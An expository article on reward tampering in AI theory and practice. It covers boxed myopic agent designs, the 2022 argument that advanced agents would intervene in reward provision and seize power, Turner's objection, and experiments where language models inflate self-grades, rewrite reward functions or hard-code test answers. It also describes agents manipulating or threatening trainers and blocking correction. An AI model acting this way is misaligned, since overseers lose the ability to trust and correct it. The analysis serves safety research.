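One remedy is to base the reward on the whole record of actions and observations. For any task that a fixed policy can reliably perform, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only as long as it follows that policy. On this grid, the function would reward the agent for moving one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. This proves that a solution exists, but a designer who could write down the right moves would not need a reward.

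In the other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead of the camera image. An agent that ignores future changes to its own predictive model then has no incentive to corrupt that model. But the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that assigns 90% probability to one state and 10% to another, and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

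Everitt and colleagues argue that a designer can combine these remedies so that, under their assumptions, an agent has no motive for any of this tampering, however capable it becomes. They concede that someone still has to specify a good reward function. An agent that never tampers with a badly chosen one will still maximise it. They also do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working against ever more capable agents. Dewey had argued the same about links between reward and human goals in general.

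### One episode in a sealed room

Hutter had already co-written a design that relies on isolation, though the walls do not have to protect the reward for long. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep a human trainer and an agent that maximises the reward she types in. They call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means that it counts only the reward of the current episode, which proceeds as follows:

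1. The trainer enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. In each cycle, the agent displays a text on a screen. The trainer types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If she presses the button that opens the door, the computer first fills all the remaining cycles with rewards of 0.
4. She leaves, and anything the agent has told her can now affect the world outside. The next episode begins when someone comes back and starts it.

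Suppose 60 cycles remain and the agent expects a reward of 0.7 in each. It has found a plan that would give it control of the world if the trainer went out and followed it. By sending her out, the agent would lose the 42 in reward it expects, and it would gain nothing from the plan's success because the episode would already be over. In the earlier examples, a short horizon failed once the agent found a fast enough way to seize the reward. Speed doesn't help here, because the door has to open, ending the episode, before anything outside can change.

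### What the agent has to believe

The argument works only if the agent understands its situation correctly, and its history may not be enough to ensure that. In one candidate program, the agent's reward is the number the trainer types; in another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the history perfectly as long as nobody has altered the memory. An agent relying on the second program might trick the trainer into starting some process outside that later changes the stored rewards of the present episode.

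Cohen and colleagues changed the prior to favour the first kind of program. A program may use unlimited memory between episodes, but each memory cell it can use during an episode multiplies its weight by a constant β below 1. A program that follows events outside the room while the door is shut needs more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen and tracks only the room. If it needs 20 more, its weight falls to about 12% with β at 0.9, and to less than a millionth with β at 0.5.

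They call a program benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. Their safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will, from some episode on, plan only with benign programs. The theorem assumes that:

- the true environment is among the candidate programs;
- every program that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one;
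- no information or influence leaves the room before the door opens, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The second assumption is plausible but unproven. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs scoring above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that bigger worlds take more memory to model, but does not show that every dangerous misunderstanding of the room takes more memory than the truth.

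A second theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor, who is separate from the trainer, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when the agent expects to learn more from it. These episodes become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues expected the agent to do far better than the mentor, but did not prove it.

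Neither theorem establishes when the guarantee begins. Cohen and colleagues argued informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there, but they acknowledged that they had not proved this. The design is even less practical than a small approximation of AIXI, because the agent has to consider programs that simulate the entire world. Like Hibbard's agent, it also plans with only the most probable program, so it could repeat the mistake with the hair dryer.

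### What the room costs

The trainer has to judge all work before she opens the door. If she asks for a cancer treatment, she can reward a convincing proposal, but she cannot wait to see whether patients recover. The agent cannot run an experiment outside, and it will not invest effort in one episode to earn more in the next. Correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones only as far as she can recognise them, a difficulty Dai had raised in 2002.

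Cohen and colleagues regarded deception as tolerable because people could discover it and try again. They suggested that a team start a new episode after receiving a proposal and ask for the best argument against it. The agent would have no reason to protect its earlier work, because its reward for that work would no longer count. With each round, the team would become better at judging proposals. But a team could act on a false proposal before finding the fault, and the agent would have had no incentive either to cause the resulting damage or to avoid it.

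Hutter's warning about teachers still applies inside the room. If frightening the trainer takes 5 cycles without reward and raises the reward she gives from 0.7 to 1 per cycle, then with 60 cycles left the agent collects a total of 55 instead of 42. Cohen and colleagues discussed a threat to cause harm outside the room, and replied that the agent can act there only through the trainer, so she could make the threat empty by doing nothing after she left. This is a good reason for her not to give in, but it helps only if she thinks of it and believes it while shut in with the agent. The design limits what the agent can gain by controlling its trainer to one episode's reward, but it does not make her safe from manipulation.

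### AIXI with a utility function in place of reward

By this time Hutter's published view of AIXI had changed. The 2019 paper describes how a reward maximiser that took over the world could secure its reward by neutralising every intelligent threat, "read: people", and concludes that AIXI itself would eventually seek power to do this. In December 2025, Hutter and Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo wrote in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They cited an argument Hutter had published with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in 2022. These are joint papers, so the wording may not be Hutter's own, but their position is much closer to the critics' than to the "likely no" of 2012.

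Wyeth and Hutter therefore replaced the reward with a utility function. Their agent keeps AIXI's universal prior but chooses the policy that maximizes the expected value of $u(h)$, where $h$ is the complete history and $u$ can be any continuous utility function. Dewey had described such agents in 2011. Wyeth and Hutter worked out when the definition makes sense for an agent that may live forever and considers every computable environment.

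Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of a history determines its score to within any chosen margin. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *t* gives a score of 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing it in the tenth cycle gives 0.9 and in the hundredth 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The same problem arises in Hutter's example of the worker who never takes a holiday.

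They also had to decide how to score a history that breaks off. They could treat the break as the agent's death, as Martin and colleagues had done, or as ignorance about what happens next, and assume the worst continuation the model allows. The choice can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, while a risky action brings 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle *t* is weighted by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>.

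| Policy | Value if a break means death | Value if a break means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The second column follows because the lowest reward in this example is 1, so even the worst continuation keeps giving reward. An agent that assumes this worst continuation takes the risky action, while one that thinks it might die takes the safe one. The mathematical treatment of histories that end follows a suggestion in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt.

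Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and "not very deep". They do not propose a particular utility function, which is the analysis's main limitation for the dispute about human reward. The difficulty that led Hutter to use reward in 2000 therefore remains.

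## The 2022 restatement and whether it applies to trained systems

In August 2022, Hutter co-authored a paper that reached the conclusion critics had drawn about his agent a decade earlier. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards will interfere with how people provide them. Cohen and Hutter then wrote an article for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which said that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

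Dewey and Bostrom started with an agent whose goal is reward, whereas the 2022 argument starts with one that is still learning what its rewards depend on. The argument is meant to explain why the agent would settle on the answer that leads to wireheading.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number that the camera reads. After some time, two models of the reward fit everything the agent has experienced:

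- In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, so the agent has to improve the world to earn more.
- In the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera reads, whatever is in front of the lens.

The models agree as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. To find out which is right, the agent can write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.7, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, discards the distal model, and from then on tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

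The test has this result because the reward arrives through the camera. Replacing the camera with a cable would not help, since the agent could then form a proximal model of the cable. Some model will always describe the last link before the agent, and every reward the agent receives will fit it. In the terms of the paper's abstract, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

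Everitt and Hutter hoped in 2016 that utility functions of this kind would have too little prior weight to matter. If the 2022 argument is right, only a low prior weight can keep these functions from mattering, because no evidence will ever lower their weight relative to the others. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, in which an agent learns its goal by interacting with a person who knows it.

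### When the test is worthwhile

The agent will run the test only if it costs little compared with the possible gain. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per cycle, control of the camera earns 1, and the test takes *k* of the remaining *n* cycles, during which the agent earns nothing. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of *p*, the test is worthwhile when

$$0.3\,p\,(n-k)>0.7\,k.$$

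The left side is the extra reward the agent expects from controlling the camera, and the right side is the honest reward it gives up.

| Share of the remaining cycles that the test takes | Probability of the proximal model above which the agent runs it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% or more | The agent never runs it |

Holding up a sheet of paper takes one cycle. An agent with 1,000 cycles left will therefore try it even if it considers the proximal model very unlikely, whereas an agent that looks only three cycles ahead will never try it.

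The probability *p* depends on the agent's prior, and AIXI's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Suppose the agent considers only these two models, and the proximal one takes more bits to describe. With 1,000 cycles left, the agent runs the one-cycle test if the proximal model is up to 8 bits longer. With a million cycles left, it runs the test if the difference is up to 18 bits. Doubling the horizon offsets about one more bit, so a designer who relies on the prior needs a stronger bias against the proximal model for an agent that plans further ahead.

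The bias could be large enough in some settings, such as Cohen's example of an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. Its distal model can treat the board as the whole world and the reward as the result of winning. A proximal model would have to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell that records who won. Cohen thought such an agent would very probably favour the distal model. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world already needs a model of that world, and adding its own camera makes that model only slightly more complex.

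### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions. The table states each in simplified form, with a case in which it might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | A system that never considers where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | An agent that always plans for the worst, or one that stays close to imitating people |
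| It has no strong prior bias against the proximal model | An agent that knows only chessboards |
| A test would cost little according to both models | An agent that counts only the near future |
| With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent in a sealed room, as in Cohen and Hutter's design of 2019 |
| A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | An agent that never becomes that capable |

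The assumptions about hypotheses, rationality, bias and cost imply that the agent will want to control its reward. The other two concern whether it can do so if humans try to stop it. Someone could accept that an agent would hold up the sheet of paper and still doubt that it could defeat everyone who tried to take the paper away.

Cohen and Hutter expected competition for energy to endanger people, much as in Bostrom's argument about an agent that keeps adding defences to its reward. The Conversation mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as threats to the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an agent that leaves people no energy for things like growing food. The 2022 paper contributes the earlier steps of the argument, which explain why an agent that starts out uncertain about its reward would end up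 defending a camera.

Cohen later estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at more than 35% if developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. He saw only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without precautions would happen to violate at least one of the six assumptions. He chose his figures to err on the side of optimism, but they were personal judgements rather than results of the formal argument.

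The article in The Conversation suggests that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. Such a ban would remove the long horizon, which is what makes the reward an agent gives up to run the test so small relative to what it could gain.

### Reward as a training signal

The main objection is that today's systems may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents optimise. AIXI predicts the reward that each action would bring and picks the action with the highest total. Engineers usually train a neural network instead, and many training methods use the reward only to adjust the network. In REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992, the adjustment after each action is

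$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them.
- $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $h$.
- $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so that this action becomes more likely.
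- $r$ is the reward received, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

A reward above the baseline makes the network more likely to repeat the action in similar situations, and a reward below it makes the network less likely to. The reward $r$ appears in the formula that changes the network, but the network itself may contain no prediction of reward and no rule for maximising it.

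This difference affects whether the agent takes the reward button. Suppose a robot that collects litter has a one-in-a-million chance of grabbing the button from its trainer in each cycle. Over 10,000 cycles of training, it has about a 1% chance of ever doing so. If it never grabs the button, the training cannot reinforce grabbing, however much reward that would have brought. AIXI would not need to try grabbing the button, because the programs it considers already predict what would happen.

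In Turner's example, the trainer of a similar robot presses the button when the robot puts rubbish in the bin. At that moment, the network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later understand how the button works, but it will judge whether to press it by the motives it has by then, which concern rubbish. It might even decide against pressing, because reinforcing itself for pressing buttons would make it collect less rubbish in future.

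Turner also answered some common arguments for expecting reward maximisers. Theorems show that certain algorithms learn the policy that earns the most reward, but they rely on conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying every action at least once. A physical robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Another argument is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes without making this their overriding aim.

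Turner accepted the critics' conclusion about AIXI itself, writing that it would always kill people and wirehead forever unless it had something like a constant reward. But he knew of no reason to think that real trained systems approach AIXI as they improve. If he is right, a proof about AIXI shows little about such systems until someone explains why training would make them explicitly pursue reward.

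Even if the objection is correct, the trainer could still lose control of the button. Turner quoted a remark by his collaborator Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent its trainer from giving it values it would not endorse. The litter robot might therefore lock the button away and go on collecting rubbish. This would not be wireheading, but the trainer could no longer correct the robot.

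### When a trained system might plan for reward

Cohen replied with a task that seems to require deliberate pursuit of reward. Suppose a developer repeatedly gives an agent an unfamiliar video game and lets it play each one 50 times. To do well, the agent has to learn from its early attempts what produces reward, and then do more of it. Cohen concluded that any system that earns high rewards in a wide range of settings must be able to do this. He expected the agent to use the same strategy elsewhere, because it would find that the strategy works there too.

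The first part of this reply is convincing, because an agent cannot master an unfamiliar game without learning what counts as success in it. The second part is weaker, because a player can become excellent at the game using a distal model of the reward, studying which moves raise the score on the screen without considering the memory cell that stores it. Cohen answered that an advanced agent would probably consider both models, and that his critics had shown only that it would consider the distal one.

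A commenter gave the example of a monk who correctly expects narcotics to feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motive makes no difference if the agent keeps revising its idea of success to match the rewards it observes and then pursues success. That is true of such an agent, but the monk does not revise his goal this way, and neither would Turner's robot. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of agent training produces.

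Both sides also drew on human psychology. Turner suggested that people learn values such as caring about dogs through reinforcement, and that these values then keep them from wireheading. Cohen objected that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for example, begins before any sexual experience could have reinforced it. If many human goals are innate, people's reluctance to pursue pleasure above everything else is weak evidence of how a machine that has learned everything from reward would behave. The same point weakens Hutter's early comparison between AIXI and people who avoid hard drugs.

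The answer also depends on the learning algorithm. Another participant in the debate pointed out that Bostrom had meant algorithms that learn to estimate future reward, like his backgammon program. REINFORCE in its basic form does not do this. A system that plans by comparing such estimates is closer to AIXI than a network trained only by strengthening its successful actions. Turner thought the key factor was probably the share of its computation that a system spends searching through possible plans. But he did not expect a program to pursue reward merely because it combined a tree search with a learned evaluation of positions, as many game-playing programs do.

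Another factor is whether learning continues after training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process that chooses its actions. If developers stop training a system before they release it, only the second process continues. In an agent that keeps learning, as in people, both run at once. An agent whose training has ended loses nothing when Hutter's trainer withholds a reward, unless it has learned to want rewards. If an agent is still learning, each reward may change what it will do next, and an agent that understands this has a reason to influence the trainer even if it does not want reward for its own sake.

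Language models raise a further possibility that Turner had not taken into account in 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if training reinforced it early, and that an agent could hardly think about reward so early. But engineers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, so it has already learned about rewards and reward-seeking machines before anyone gives it a reward. If it considers what its graders want while solving a problem, a high reward may strengthen that habit. It may also learn from the text that intelligent machines seek reward, and seek it too because it regards itself as one.

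Varied training could add to this effect. Thinking about what will earn reward helps with any task, from solving a maze to writing a sonnet, whereas knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes. Training on many kinds of task might therefore reinforce an interest in reward more often than an interest in any one task. Turner had noticed this in 2022, but replied that the training would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

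By 2025, Turner considered direct pursuit of reward more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. He said a system would prove him wrong if, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, it preferred more reward to completing the task when it could not have both. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and do all this without having been instructed or deliberately trained to seek reward.

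### Experiments on language models

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting of Ateneo de Manila University tested what happens when a language model determines its own reward. The experiment that Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describe used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about eight and seven billion weights. The models had three tasks:

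- decide whether a film review was positive or negative;
- do arithmetic with single-digit numbers;
- summarise a news article in one sentence, for a score based on how many words and phrases the summary shared with a reference summary.

Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, reusing the same 100 examples of a task. They compared three arrangements. The last column gives the average difference between the model's own grade and its true score on the summaries.

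| Arrangement | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward | Excess of grade over true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score | – |
| Honest | Yes | The true score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades determined its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In the control arrangement, both were about 0.20. On the film reviews, where a right answer is easier to recognise, the reward exceeded the true score by a smaller margin, about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right while giving itself inflated grades, so a model can exaggerate its success and still do its task.

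The honest and selfgrade arrangements used the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of that link. Linking the reward to the grade added about 0.37 to the excess on the summaries. The other 0.55, or about 60% of the total, appeared even when an inflated grade brought no benefit. Africa and Ting attribute this part to overconfidence. Some of it may also come from the scoring method, because a good summary can share few words with the reference, and a model that graded it fairly would then seem to inflate its grade.

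Africa and Ting also proved that an agent that maximises its reward will always manipulate the measurement if doing so brings the full reward and honest work brings less. The proof makes the same comparison as the example of serving and seizing, but with no penalty for taking control. If honest work brings at most 0.7, choosing it once over manipulation loses at least 0.3, which the agent can never recover. But the proof concerns the best possible policy for earning reward, while Turner asks whether training leads to an agent that looks for that policy.

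The experiment does not settle this question, because both sides would expect its result. Each answer came with a grade, and in the selfgrade arrangement a higher grade meant a higher reward. REINFORCE would therefore make high grades more frequent even in a model with no concept of reward. The model did not have to discover the reward channel or plan how to control it, because Africa and Ting had built the grade into its output.

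Experimenters could test whether a model has only a habit of writing high grades or is seeking reward by telling it, after training, that its reward now depends on an independent grader. A model with only the habit would probably go on writing high grades, while a model that sought reward would put its effort into the answer or try to influence the new grader. Africa and Ting did not run such a test. They recommend separating a model's grades from its reward, but warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might exaggerate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

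In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to testing for an interest in the reward itself. It trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner regards this as support for his prediction. The result suggests that cheating on tasks seldom develops into tampering with the reward, at least in the models of that time. But the few cases of tampering came from models that had never practised it.

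Turner distinguishes such tampering from what he calls specification gaming, which is common in language models. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. This satisfies the tests in an unintended way but leaves the reward function unchanged. The model's motive is hard to establish. If it writes in its reasoning that it wants a higher reward, it may be seeking reward for its own sake or may only mean that it wants to do well.

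The distinction matters less to a trainer who cannot tell good work from bad. The agent that sends her only convincing but flawed proofs would not have to touch the button or even know it existed, since training could reinforce the kind of proof she accepted. Turner's objection therefore counts against the prediction that trained systems will seize the reward channel, but not against Dai's claim that a less intelligent judge will reward the wrong work.

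### A new version of the trainer

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and the textbook author Richard Sutton revived the proposal to use reward from people in advanced AI (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They expect the next generation of AI to become superhuman mainly by learning from its own experience, whereas current language models learn mainly from human text and judgements.

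Silver and Sutton propose that such agents take their rewards from measurements of the world, with a person's feedback deciding which measurements count. A user who wants to become fitter might have an agent whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and step count. If the user is dissatisfied with the results, the system adjusts how it combines these measurements. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's satisfaction as the higher goal and the measurements as the lower one. They expect this to let people correct a badly chosen reward before it does serious harm.

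This arrangement is faster than having a person judge every output, because a fitness tracker can supply a reward every second and the user need only comment now and then. But the agent could still manipulate the feedback at both levels. It could raise the step count by persuading the user to attach the tracker to a dog. Her dissatisfaction would correct this only if she noticed that she was no fitter, and an agent good at flattery might keep her satisfied anyway.

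Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that learn in a similar way to the brain, replied to the proposal the same year in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agreed that powerful future AI would consist of reinforcement learning agents, and thought they would have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learns to plan in games, than with language models. But he strongly disagreed that anyone already knew, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare.

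Byrnes objected to relying on "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers run an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward function and try again. The loop works well with a game-playing program, which cannot stop its developers from changing it. An agent that can plan in the real world might foresee the change and act to prevent it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The user's feedback would then arrive too late, or the agent would have influenced it.

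Turner's argument does not fully answer this objection. An agent that came to value high step counts, and not reward itself, would still have a reason to prevent its user from changing the measurements. Silver and Sutton's agents would also keep learning throughout their lives, so the user's feedback would still shape their goals once they could understand and influence it. However, Byrnes's objection applies only to agents that plan well enough to anticipate their developers, and it does not establish when such agents will exist.

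A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers might have to solve much of this problem anyway to build extremely capable systems. He cited two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as evidence, though he said he could easily change his mind. Developers have a commercial reason to stop a model from faking test results, since customers who discover the faked results will stop paying for its work. They have less reason to remove faults that neither they nor their customers can detect.
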